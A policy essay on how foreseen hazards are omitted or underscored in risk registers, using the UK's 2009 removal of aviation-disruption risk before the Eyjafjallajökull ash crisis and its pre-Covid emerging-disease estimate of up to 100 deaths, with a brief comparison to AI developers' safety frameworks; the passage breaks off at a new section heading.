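# How Foreseen Hazards Get Left Off AI Risk Registers

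## What a risk register is and where a hazard can drop out

A risk register is an organisation's formal list of what could go wrong. Each entry usually has a score, an owner responsible for it, and a note of the planned measures. Governments keep registers of national emergencies, companies keep registers of threats to their business, and universities and charities keep them too. People plan from these lists, so a hazard that is left off gets attention only if somebody happens to remember it.

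A hazard is sometimes missing from a risk register even though specialists described it years before it did any damage. The UK's national system is a useful example because the government has published most of its method, and the Covid-19 public inquiry has published some of the rest.

### How the UK builds its register

The UK government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Since 2008 it has also published a public version, the National Risk Register (NRR). The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July 2026 and is meant for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations. It has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's accompanying booklet, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

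An entry is short. This is a condensed version of one from the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, with the score that the same risk had in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). (The Cabinet Office is the department that coordinates the rest of the government.)

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and theme | 43, natural and environmental hazards |
| Score | Impact 3 (moderate), likelihood 4 (5 to 25%) |
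| Scenario | Ash enters UK airspace during a three-month eruption. Flights suffer severe disruption for up to 15 days and moderate disruption for 10 more |
| Milder variation | Two weeks of smaller plumes, with winds carrying the ash away from the UK |
| Worse variation | A very large eruption spreads ash and gas across the northern hemisphere and causes a humanitarian crisis |
| Response | The Met Office forecasts the ash; consular staff help stranded travellers |
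| Recovery | Airlines may need days to clear the backlog |

Only the middle scenario gets a score. The two variations are for planners to consider. The public entry also doesn't name an owner, so a reader can't tell from it which department wrote the scenario.

However, the UK assigns each risk to a lead government department, called the risk owner, which is responsible for assessing the risk and, in most cases, for planning the response. Under *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, the top civil servant in each department is accountable to the minister, and the minister to Parliament.

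The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely ones are excluded. The owner then estimates the chance of that scenario happening at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, which can change much faster. For an attack, analysts weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. The owner also rates the harm on seven dimensions, including deaths, economic cost, public outrage and damage to foreign relations, and officials combine the ratings into one impact score. Panels from industry, academia, charities and local services challenge the result. Finally, officials place the risk on a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid that plots how probable each risk is against how much harm it would do, and publish what they think they safely can.

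The likelihood bands and the names of the impact levels below come from the 2026 guide, and the example figures for deaths and cost come from the 2025 edition. Each risk has separate scores for likelihood and impact, so a catastrophic risk can have a likelihood score of 1.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
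| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The top band starts at 25% because, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely. Other organisations divide the scale very differently. The University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale* labels anything up to 25% "negligible", so a hazard with a one-in-five chance of occurring would be in the second-highest band on the Cabinet Office's scale and the lowest on the university's.

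The score helps determine whether a risk gets its own plan. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an internal Cabinet Office description of the NSRA method, apparently from 2019, in which officials colour the matrix from green to red. Red risks are likely to need their own plans, while planners can rely on generic arrangements for much of the rest.

Other registers also reuse national scores and methods, so a mistake in the national register is likely to be repeated in them. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *Community Risk Register* (2026) is one of the local registers that emergency services and councils draw up together. Its compilers use the national information and score wherever possible, discount national risks that don't apply to an inland county, such as coastal flooding, and add local ones. In its *Module 1 report*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that before the pandemic the governments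 of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had simply copied the UK method. Scotland's 2018 assessment did little more than replace the UK population figures with Scottish ones.

Whether a hazard is listed can also depend on whether it is acute or chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event that calls for an emergency response, like a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that causes damage over years, like climate change or antibiotic resistance. The 2020 register included both kinds, but the government removed chronic risks from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023.

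### Eight places to lose a hazard

A hazard has to pass every step in the sequence to be published. Several of the obstacles below are explicit tests in the internal method that the Inquiry published. The others follow from how the system works.

1. Nobody collects it. In the internal method, a new risk gets in when a department or agency proposes it, with a written case and references to the original sources. Officials do consult outside experts when they draw up the list. But the tasks that the Cabinet Office gives its expert reviewers all concern risks that a department has already submitted. An academic with a worrying paper needs a department to take it up.

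2. It falls outside the scope. The scenario must either meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or pose a serious threat to national security, and since 2022 it must also be acute. Scoring concentrates on harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

3. Nobody can write it as one scenario. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the 2019 method for the government, and in *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that it is hard to define a worst case, or measure its impact, for a risk that doesn't arrive as a discrete event. Combinations are awkward too. Under the internal method, owners noted which risks might coincide, but nobody scored the coincidence.

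4. Its score is too low. Officials could exclude a scenario with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next year or two, or one whose impact wouldn't stretch central government. How much this catches depends heavily on the time horizon.

5. Nobody owns it. The owner writes the scenario and fills in the scores, so a hazard that belongs to no department has nobody to do either. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that hit the whole system at once, and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The UK government decided to keep the model and strengthen the Cabinet Office's role, on the grounds that departments have the expertise and the contacts in their sectors. Its example was a national power cut, which has an obvious home in the energy department. The argument is weaker for a hazard that straddles five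 departments and is central to none.

6. Officials judge the evidence too weak. A lack of evidence is itself one of the listed grounds for exclusion. For attacks, the method asks for credible evidence that somebody has both the intent and the capability, and that the country is vulnerable. The Royal Academy of Engineering noted that likelihood is especially hard to quantify for events that have never occurred, which puts new hazards at a disadvantage from the start.

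7. Officials keep it out of the public version. For the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), they withheld highly sensitive information in a small number of cases, for security or commercial reasons. There is a milder form of this. Officials merge some sensitive risks into a group and plot the average of their scores, so an outsider can't see how bad the worst member of the group is.

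8. A review takes it off. In July 2026 the government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from the register. Defence Online (2026) attributed the change to the UK's success in reducing its dependence on Russian gas.

Under the internal method, a risk that misses the thresholds goes onto a list of "risks under review" to be reconsidered later. But according to the same document, the work that a risk would create is part of the decision about whether to list it. When the steering group of officials considers a new risk, it asks where the scenario would fall on the matrix and what adding it would mean for contingency planning.

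The government has a reasonable defence of this filtering. It picks a representative set of risks instead of trying to list them all, and plans for the consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power. If this works, leaving out a hazard does little harm as long as its effects resemble those of something on the list. But sometimes they don't. The Royal Academy of Engineering pointed out that even different versions of one risk can need different responses.

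### What counts as foreseen

A hazard is foreseen only if identifiable specialists described it in a document written before the organisation finalised the register in question. They need not have predicted the date. The definition has to be strict because, after a disaster, it is easy to find someone who seems to have seen it coming, and even easier to decide that everyone should have.

The Welsh Government's register of risks to its own work illustrates the rule. The register named pandemic influenza in 2014, but by 2019 it had only a general "disruption event". The missing influenza entry qualifies because UK risk assessments had consistently described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk since 2005, long before Welsh officials settled the 2019 list. Andrew Goodall, who became the Welsh Government's top civil servant in 2021, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry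 that "in hindsight" the risk scores should have been higher. His admission can't count as foresight because it came after the pandemic.

Some omissions are justified. A register that listed every hazard any specialist had ever described would be too long to plan from, and some hazards should be removed. A foreseen hazard doesn't have to be on the register, but someone should have decided whether to include it and given a reason.

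### Five outcomes

A hazard can drop out of a register in different ways, and the remedy depends on which. It may be absent, meaning it never had an entry, or removed, as the Russian gas risk was.

A hazard may also be listed but scored too low, which is harder to notice because the entry is there. In the 2025 edition of its register, the UK government gave the failure of water infrastructure an impact of 1 (minor). In 2026 it raised the score to 5 (catastrophic). It attributes the change to further analysis, which pointed to much more significant effects on essential services than it had anticipated. By the government's own later assessment, the earlier score was far too low. Showing whether anyone had foreseen those larger effects would require a document from before January 2025.

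Officials may also have moved the hazard to another list. Serious and organised crime left the register in 2023 because the government now defined it as chronic, although by the Cabinet Office's figures it costs the UK at least £37 billion a year. Moving a risk like this is defensible, and the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended assessing chronic risks in a separate but linked process. But the 2023 register only briefly described a few chronic risks, including climate change and AI, and the 2025 edition only had a table of names. The government didn't publish its full *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks, until July 2025, almost two years after the scored entries had left the register.

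Finally, somebody may have merged the hazard into another risk, as Welsh officials did with influenza. The register still nominally covers the hazard, but someone who reads only "disruption event" is unlikely to ask about antivirals or hospital beds.

### The equivalent at an AI developer

AI developers rarely call anything they publish a risk register, but some have a frontier safety framework, which serves much the same purpose. It is a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The capabilities correspond to a register's entries, the thresholds to its scores, and the required safeguards to its planned measures. OpenAI calls the entries in its Preparedness Framework "tracked categories". A hazard can drop out of such a framework in most of the ways it can drop out of the UK's register: it may fall outside the scope,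 nobody may find a way to test for it, or the company may delete it in a revision. The developer's own rules then no longer require anyone to look for it before a model is released.

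## Volcanic ash, dropped from the UK assessment in 2009

When ash from an Icelandic volcano closed British airspace in April 2010, the government's classified risk assessment had no entry for volcanic ash. In 2009, officials had removed an entry that might have covered it, on natural disasters disrupting aviation. A committee of MPs later looked into the removal but got no explanation.

### What scientists knew about ash and Iceland

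The danger to aircraft had long been known by then. Most volcanic ash melts at temperatures that large jet engines reach in normal use. In a Commons debate reproduced by PACTS, a transport safety group, one speaker described two near-disasters. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into ash south-east of Jakarta, and all four engines shut down. The plane glided from 37,000 feet to 13,500 feet before the pilot could restart them, and one soon failed again. In December 1989 a KLM 747 lost all four engines in ash near Anchorage and dropped 14,000 feet.

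Geologists also knew how often Iceland erupts. Sir John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2008 to 2013, used figures from a 2007 paper by Thordarson and Larsen in his slides for a Royal Society talk, *Science advice & risk management in government* (2010). Iceland has 30 potentially active volcanic systems and 205 eruptions on the historical record, an average of 25 per century. About 78% of them were explosive, the kind that throws ash into the air.

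An eruption in Iceland affects British airports only if the wind brings the ash south. The Department for Transport's *Transport hazard summary volcanic eruptions* gives a 20% chance of an ash plume over northern Europe in any ten years. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 11% over five years, well inside the second-highest likelihood band on the government's present scale. Officials may not have had this estimate in 2009, but it suggests that such a plume would not have been a freak event.

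It is harder to establish whether anyone had told the government. The Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) reports that some earth scientists claimed they had been warning of major disruption from Icelandic eruptions for years and felt that the government had taken little notice. Sue Loughlin, head of volcanology at the British Geological Survey, told the same committee that the eruption was no great surprise to volcanologists, "but somehow that message hadn't got through to Government". An MP read out Loughlin's words in a September 2011 debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011* (2011).

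Both statements date from after the eruption, when people can easily misremember having given a warning. The society didn't name the scientists or say which officials they had warned and when. The 2007 paper and the two engine failures are much stronger evidence that specialists had foreseen the hazard.

According to the society, one reason scientists and officials might not have been talking was that volcanologists had lost confidence in the government's advice system over its handling of the eruption on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean. The eruption began in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital.

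### The removal and the eruption

The Science and Technology Committee, which examines the government's use of science, published its report on the ash crisis and three other case studies in March 2011. UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), the committee's own summary, states that "the risk of disruption to aviation caused by a natural disaster" was removed from the assessment in 2009. LSE's *Government's attitude to scientific advice is that it is something to reach* (2011) counts over 40 written submissions and 32 witnesses in the inquiry. Even so, the MPs could not give a reason for the removal. Smulian's *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'* (2011) quotes their report as saying that "no explanation was provided".

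The risk was within the scope of the assessment, because the legal definition of a civil emergency, given in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, includes disruption of transport. Officials may have dropped it because they thought the chance too small, or folded it into a wider risk, but without a written reason outsiders can't tell. Andrew Miller, the Labour MP who chaired the committee, told the September debate that he still hadn't found anyone who would admit responsibility.

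Miller was also certain that earth scientists would have gone straight to the minister as soon as they saw the risk removed. But the assessment was classified, so most of them couldn't see it, and neither could Miller's own committee.

The eruption of Eyjafjallajökull closed British airspace for about a week. The University of Reading (2021) put the toll across Europe at 100,000 cancelled flights and more than 10 million people directly affected, and cited an industry estimate that airlines worldwide lost £130 million a day. Smith, Brown and colleagues (2010) counted 5 million people stranded. The Commons committee put the cost to the UK economy at hundreds of millions of pounds, which counts as moderate, or 3 out of 5, on the government's present scale. The eruption was a moderate emergency with a fairly high chance of happening, the kind a risk register should cover well.

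Much of the disruption came from having no agreed safe level of ash. The only guidance was to avoid ash altogether, so flights stopped while engineers worked out what concentration a plane could tolerate. Ten years later, Beddington told a House of Lords committee that the physics behind the rule was "nonsensical", because the damage depends on how long an engine spends in a given concentration. He had some sympathy with the engineers, though, because few people want to test ash on an engine that costs millions of pounds.

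Keeping the entry might have improved the government's response. The committee thought the government would "undoubtedly" have coped better if it had heard the scientists' concerns. The British Geophysical Association (2010), however, thought that given what anyone knew at the time, the authorities probably couldn't have reopened the airspace sooner without unacceptable risk. It added that many of the measurements needed for better forecasts take years of work before any threat is visible, and that a satellite can take around 20 years from conception to launch.

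These views are compatible. If the entry had survived the 2009 review, planners would have had a year at most, which is too short to build a monitoring network but long enough to ask the airline regulator what level of ash was safe. The eruption of another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, in May 2011 lends this some support. The Civil Aviation Authority had more specific guidance ready, and the disruption in Scotland and northern England was brief. Eruptions differ, though, so I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

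### Had anyone thought of it?

Beddington and the committee gave different accounts of why the assessment had no entry for ash. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Beddington said that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanos in Iceland" when he took the job. He called this a very large error, since Icelandic volcanoes erupt about every four years. The committee had found that officials dropped the risk from the assessment "despite warnings from earth scientists".

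Beddington had treated the gap as an oversight from the start. According to *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business* (2010), the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary of the Royal Society meeting, he attributed it to the volcano's 50-year quiet period and to new patterns of air travel. The quiet period is a weak explanation because ash from any of Iceland's 30 volcanic systems can stop flights, and his own slides that evening had the figures for the whole island. In March 2011 he conceded to the BBC, in *We failed to predict that it was a likely event* (2011), that volcanic events should have been "on the risk register".

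Beddington was also poorly placed to know what officials had considered. He said the chief scientific adviser's role in the assessment was "really very minor" when he arrived. The committee called this detachment a serious concern and gave a second example of it. In December 2010, after severe winter weather, the Transport Secretary announced that Beddington would look into the planning assumptions for future winters. Severe weather was already in the assessment, so the MPs inferred that he had had little or no say in how officials assessed it.

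The committee's account is also easy to misread. The entry that officials removed was about natural disasters and aviation in general, and the published evidence doesn't show that it mentioned volcanoes. CSaP, a science policy centre in Cambridge, wrote up a talk by Miller as though volcanic ash itself had been taken off the register. The phrase "despite warnings" doesn't mean that officials weighed the warnings and overruled them, since Loughlin thought the message had never reached the government and the committee itself suspected a breakdown in communication.

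The assessment once had an entry broad enough to include ash. Officials removed it in 2009, when specialists had already published enough to show that ash was a real danger. Nobody has shown that those officials had Iceland in mind. A chief scientific adviser remembered no entry at all, while the MPs found that one had been deleted. Both accounts could be true if officials deleted the general entry without realising that Icelandic ash was the most likely way for that risk to occur, but this is a guess.

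But "nobody had thought" can't be right for the government as a whole. The Met Office, a government body, ran the London Volcanic Ash Advisory Centre, whose advice the aviation authorities relied on during the eruption. Somebody in the public sector was watching for ash, but not the people compiling the risk assessment.

### Who should have caught it

The failure came at the review stage, where officials could remove a risk without a scientist's agreement and without leaving a reason that a parliamentary committee could find two years later. If they had needed a volcanologist's signature, or even had to call the British Geological Survey, someone would probably have pointed out the risk from Iceland's volcanoes.

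It was also unclear whose job it was to object. Lord Adonis, the Transport Secretary during the eruption, told the committee to put its question about the lack of preparation to the Civil Aviation Authority, according to SASIG (2010), an aviation group that reported on the hearing. Miller thought the authority should have pulled the science together and advised the Cabinet Office. He also recalled that when the Montserrat volcano erupted, he was in the Caribbean with the Royal Navy, and a helicopter pilot refused to fly closer because the slightest dust in the engines could bring the aircraft down. So the Ministry of Defence had known about the problem for years but had not passed the knowledge on.

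Beddington saw this as a general weakness of giving each risk to one department. His informal remedy was to point out, at his weekly meetings with the departments' chief scientific advisers, that a risk assigned to transport, say, also mattered to defence.

### What the committee asked for and what it got

The committee recommended that nobody sign off the assessment until the chief scientific adviser was satisfied that officials had properly considered every risk needing scientific input. It also wanted an independent scientific committee to review the assessment, partly because the public and most of Parliament couldn't read it. It repeated an earlier call to move the Government Office for Science, which supports the adviser, into the Cabinet Office.

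The government replied in May 2011 and sent a supplementary response in June. In the September debate Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, said the government had accepted most of the committee's conclusions. Miller described the result on the adviser's role as a "partial success", which seems more accurate. Maude promised an independent scientific advice group in time for the 2012 assessment. He had also sent Beddington the draft of the 2011 assessment for comment, but he didn't offer him a veto. He said nothing about moving the Government Office for Science, which stayed in the business department.

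The adviser's influence grew. Sir Mark Walport, who succeeded Beddington in 2013, co-signed the foreword to the 2016 assessment with the minister. But Walport told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the job was to make sure relevant science advice was available, and that it did not carry overall responsibility for the assessment (*Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 21 June 2023*, 2023).

The government added the volcanic risks fairly quickly once it had decided to. They were still missing in March 2011, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*. In September, Maude told MPs that the 2011 assessment would include two. Sources date the addition to either 2011 or 2012 because the risks were added to two documents. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) lists them as new in the 2012 public register,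 which officials had based on the classified 2011 assessment. The public register therefore had no volcanic entry until about two years after the eruption.

One of the two risks was a repeat of 2010, an explosive eruption rich in ash. The other was a less likely but much more severe eruption that releases gas, which could reach toxic levels on the ground and at the altitude where planes fly. Beddington pointed to an Icelandic eruption of this type in the 18th century. Including the gas eruption is a good sign, because it means officials had considered other kinds of Icelandic eruption besides the one that had just happened.

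In the September debate, Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, said officials should dismiss a risk from the assessment only on scientific advice and evidence. This was the closest anyone came to asking for a rule against what had happened in 2009. Maude didn't respond to the point, and nothing he promised that day required officials to record why they had removed a risk. They would have to do so in a rejected-hazard log, which records the hazards an organisation has considered and decided not to list.

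## Coronavirus, rated before 2020 at up to 100 deaths

When Covid-19 reached the UK, the UK's risk register already had an entry that covered it. The 2017 edition, the last before the pandemic, listed "emerging infectious diseases" alongside pandemic influenza. For influenza, the Cabinet Office allowed for up to half the population falling ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. It allowed for several thousand cases and "up to 100 fatalities" from other new diseases. In January 2023 Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that the UK had suffered some 211,000 deaths, about 2,000 times the register's upper figure for new diseases.

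This hazard was still on the register, and it had an owner. Officials reassessed it every two years, and a committee of specialists had looked at the numbers. The problem was the scenario officials chose to score.

### How officials arrived at the number

The Department of Health owned both disease risks. The Covid-19 Inquiry has published two of its classified entries for new diseases: the 2014 one, as Department of Health (2024), and the 2016 one that lay behind the 2017 register, as part of Cabinet Office (2024). (Until 2019 the classified document went by the name National Risk Assessment.)

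In 2014 the department modelled its scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected over 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. The department assumed 2,000 cases in the UK and a fatality rate of up to 10%, or at most 200 deaths. The victims would be returning travellers, their families and close contacts, and some hospital staff. The department used the same method for food-borne disease, adjusting the figures from a German *E. coli* outbreak with about 4,000 cases and 50 deaths for population to get 3,000 cases and 40 deaths.

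For the 2019 assessment, the department switched to MERS, another coronavirus disease. In 2015 a single traveller had started an outbreak in South Korea that infected 186 people and killed 38. In the Department of Health's *Risk assessment template* (2018), officials assumed about 200 UK cases and 40 to 70 deaths. They based the lower figure on the Korean toll and the upper one on the 35% fatality rate among all known MERS cases.

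The figures varied between editions, as the table shows. The 2015 figure comes from the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015), and those for the finished 2016 and 2019 assessments come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

| Document | Status | Worst-case deaths from a new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 assessment | classified | 200 |
| 2015 register | public | about 100 |
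| 2016 assessment | classified | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2017 register | public | up to 100 |
| 2018 template | internal draft | 40 to 70 |
| 2019 assessment | classified | 200 |

In 2017 the highest figure in the public register was just below the lowest figure in the classified assessment it was based on, and none of these documents explains why.

Officials seem to have given the likelihood less thought. In 2014 the department put the chance between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over five years. In 2018 it gave the same odds over two years, although a shorter period should make an outbreak less likely. The explanatory note still said "over 5 years", so somebody had probably pasted in the old sentence.

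A bigger problem was that the scenario was based on outbreaks that health authorities had contained, so it assumed containment. In the 2018 template, infection control limits the disease mostly to one region, schools stay open, and the railways and police are unaffected. The influenza scenario assumed that countermeasures would be ineffective. This difference in assumptions accounts for part of the gap between 100 deaths from a new disease and 750,000 from influenza, but anyone comparing the two figures would conclude that new diseases were far less dangerous.

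### What specialists had said

The department's own advisers had been more careful than its scenario suggests. The department recorded that its expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, had endorsed the SARS figures. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the committee's February 2013 advice came with a caveat. The committee thought an outbreak like SARS was likely, but "beyond that no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". It gave no estimate for a larger outbreak, and the register left that possibility out.

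Others had described the larger outbreak. The *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment*, a draft US government document, had a separate entry for emerging diseases other than influenza and called those with pandemic potential a major worldwide risk. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to a Lords committee on risk planning, Sam Hilton, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that academic papers and other assessments of global risks available in 2017 had warned that non-influenza pandemics could kill millions.

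Officials also knew the scenario was uncertain. The 2016 entry recorded "low confidence" in the assessment of new diseases and "high confidence" in the one for influenza. Two years later, the department acknowledged in the template that sustained human-to-human transmission of a new airborne disease was possible, but it still scored a scenario in which this didn't happen.

Before the government settled the 2017 register, specialists had put on record the hazard of a new respiratory disease spreading widely from person to person, although nobody had predicted Covid-19 itself.

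### Why planning followed influenza

Planners had good reasons to put influenza first. It had caused three pandemics in the 20th century, and the Inquiry accepts that experts throughout the Western world considered it the greatest pandemic threat. The planners' mistake was to treat it as representative of all pandemics. The assessment rated only influenza at pandemic scale, so nobody had an obvious reason to plan for any other disease on that scale.

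An influenza plan is a poor substitute for a coronavirus plan because it relies on antivirals and a vaccine. For influenza, the government held a stockpile of antivirals and expected a vaccine at least four to six months after a pandemic began. But in the 2018 template, the department noted that a new disease would probably have no effective vaccine and that existing antivirals might not work. The remaining option would be to slow the spread, but according to Hilton, the influenza strategy discussed little beyond isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, and it didn't mention lockdowns.

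The 2017 register stated that contingency plans existed for "many emerging infectious diseases". When the Inquiry asked to see them, it received the Health Protection Agency's interim SARS plan from December 2003 and an interim MERS plan from 2014 that Public Health England had marked as internal. It received no UK-wide plan for either disease, or for any other of the same class, and was "not … satisfied that such plans ever existed".

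Making one department responsible for the risk may even have hidden the problem. The Department of Health could plan for hospitals, but it couldn't order the Home Office to build quarantine facilities at the border or the Treasury to pay people to stay at home. The department also supplied the estimate that made such measures look unnecessary. Other specialists could challenge the assessment, but none of the five review groups named in the 2016 document specialised in infectious disease, though the document may not have named every group.

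### What the exercises showed

The government had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak four years before Covid-19. The MERS outbreak in South Korea worried Dame Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, who invited health officials to a one-day exercise on how the system would cope with MERS patients in England (Davies, 2016). It took place in Westminster on 15 February 2016, and Public Health England reported on it in *Exercise Alice* (2016).

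Alice was a tabletop discussion of a large outbreak, not a simulation of a pandemic, but the participants still raised many of the right questions. The London Economic lists some of the 12 actions they recommended: making sure there was enough protective equipment, setting up a web-based tracing tool, and reviewing the evidence on quarantine and self-isolation to propose a workable approach. The UK had to deal with all of these in a hurry in 2020.

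It is hard to find out what became of the actions. UKHSA (2023), the agency that replaced Public Health England, said in reply to a request for the documents that it held only some of them, because several actions had been outside its predecessor's remit. Public Health England did publish guidance on MERS for clinicians and travellers. But Emma Reed, an official whose job included pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or "track and trace" with her. Ministers received routine updates on exercises, but according to government records, none of them had a copy of the Alice report until December 2020, after a freedom of information request for it.

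The exercise also had no visible effect on the register, whose figure of "up to 100 fatalities" came out 19 months later. Two years after Alice, the department was still treating the Korean outbreak as the worst case, although the exercise had shown that the health service needed to improve before it could handle a similar outbreak.

Exercise Cygnus, a much larger three-day exercise in October 2016, tested the response to a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded in Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) that the UK's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. DHSC, the renamed health department, says in *Annex A* that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and has acted on each. Hilton, however, maintains that the department never updated its pandemic influenza plans after Cygnus.

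Coronavirus's low score doesn't fully explain why the country was unprepared. Pandemic influenza had the highest rating in the register for years, and Exercise Cygnus showed that the country still wasn't ready for it.

### A scale that stops at 1,000 deaths

The scoring system made the gap between the two diseases look small. The 2015 matrix in the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1* rated the impact of new diseases at 3 and pandemic influenza at 5, although the worst cases used for those scores differed by a factor of several thousand.

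Each level of the impact scale covers about five times as many deaths as the one below, but in HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) the top level takes in everything above 1,000. On this measure, an accident that kills 1,001 people gets the same score as a pandemic that kills 100,000. If the levels carried on in the same steps, they would look like this:

| Level | Deaths | What would fall there |
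|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41–200 | the 2017 figure for new diseases (up to 100) |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | |
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | the low end of the influenza range (20,000) |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | Covid-19 when it had killed 100,000 |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | Covid-19 by January 2023 (211,000) |
| 9 | 625,001–3,125,000 | the worst case for influenza (750,000) |

Hilton did a similar calculation when the death toll had passed 100,000 and rated Covid-19 a 7 or 8. The later toll clearly makes it an 8, five levels above the pre-2020 estimate.

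The department's scenario was far below the cap, and a longer scale would still have put it at level 3, so the cap didn't cause the original mistake. But the cap removes the reason to look further once a scenario passes 1,000 deaths, because finding out that it could pass 100,000 wouldn't raise its score for deaths. A minister looking at the grid also can't tell a terrible accident from a national catastrophe.

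### Was the estimate reasonable at the time?

The civil servants whom Hilton and a co-author interviewed thought the 2017 figures were justifiable on the evidence available. SARS had produced no confirmed cases in the UK, and MERS spread mainly in hospitals and households, so anyone forecasting the next outbreak from those two diseases would have expected a small one.

But the register was supposed to describe a worst case, and for that purpose the same evidence supports a higher ceiling. Officials had high confidence in their understanding of influenza and gave it a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths. Their confidence about new diseases was low, which should have led them to a wider range, but they set the ceiling at 100 deaths.

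The department's own 2018 template gives HIV as its first example of a new infection to have emerged in recent decades, and the department estimated that 89,400 people in the UK were living with it in 2016. HIV spreads too slowly to be the kind of acute emergency the register covers, but it shows that new diseases don't always stay among travellers and hospital staff.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team behind the assessment from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that no government can plan for everything, so it should build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. She added that her team "did not realistically have the capacity" for several pandemic scenarios. That would be a fair reason not to prepare dozens of scenarios, but it doesn't do much to explain why the team couldn't add one to the two it already had. The government did include broader pandemic scenarios in 2022,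 though by then it had far more reason to find the staff.

Some witnesses went further and described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The Inquiry rejected this, concluding that after SARS and MERS another coronavirus outbreak, even a pandemic, was foreseeable. That seems right. The officials' figure of up to 100 deaths was a defensible guess at the next outbreak but too low as a worst case.

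### What the reviews found and what has changed

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in November 2021 that the government had prepared for an influenza pandemic and for a small outbreak of a dangerous new disease. The government had no detailed plans for many of the wider consequences of a pandemic like Covid-19, such as disrupted schooling and lost jobs.

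A month later, the House of Lords committee that Arbuthnot chaired criticised the assessment as a whole in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Its members, who had read a restricted version of it, found a bias against unlikely but severe risks and warned that scoring risks by likelihood and impact could create false confidence. The government accepted all but two of their recommendations.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry was the most direct about blame. Its first report, in July 2024, called the missing scenario "a fundamental error" by the health department and the Cabinet Office team. It found that officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario and planned to cope with a disease instead of stopping it. They had also neglected the knock-on effects of a pandemic and the response to it, overlooked people who were already vulnerable, and failed to connect the assessment to practical plans.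 To reduce the reliance on a single scenario, the report recommended writing several for each risk and giving less weight to likelihood.

People inside the system had pointed out several of these faults years earlier. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, warned in 2010 that readers could mistake a reasonable worst-case scenario for a prediction. Sir Mark Walport, then chief scientific adviser, told the Prime Minister in 2013 that departments used the assessment inconsistently when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He raised it twice more in 2014 and later told the Inquiry he had begun "to sound like a broken record". In July 2019, months before the pandemic began, his successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond that the method didn't capture the links between risks well enough. Hammond agreed that this was worth exploring.

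The government has since fixed part of this. The 2022 assessment has more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. The Inquiry welcomed these but described the improvements as unfinished. In January 2025 the UK government reported that it had set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, brought more outside challenge into the risk assessment and designed a national programme of exercises. A separate assessment of health risks, UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), came out in June 2026. It covers a selection of the most significant health risks facing the UK over the next five years, in more detail than the national register does.

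The impact scale, however, still stops at 5.

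## The likelihood cut-off and the two-year horizon in the UK assessment

Whether a hazard gets into the UK's assessment depends partly on how likely officials think it is and how far ahead they look. In 2019 a scenario generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, and officials considered only the next two years. After two outside reviews, the government lengthened the horizon for accidents and natural hazards in 2022. Its published description of the new method doesn't mention the likelihood cut-off.

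### The 1 in 100,000 cut-off

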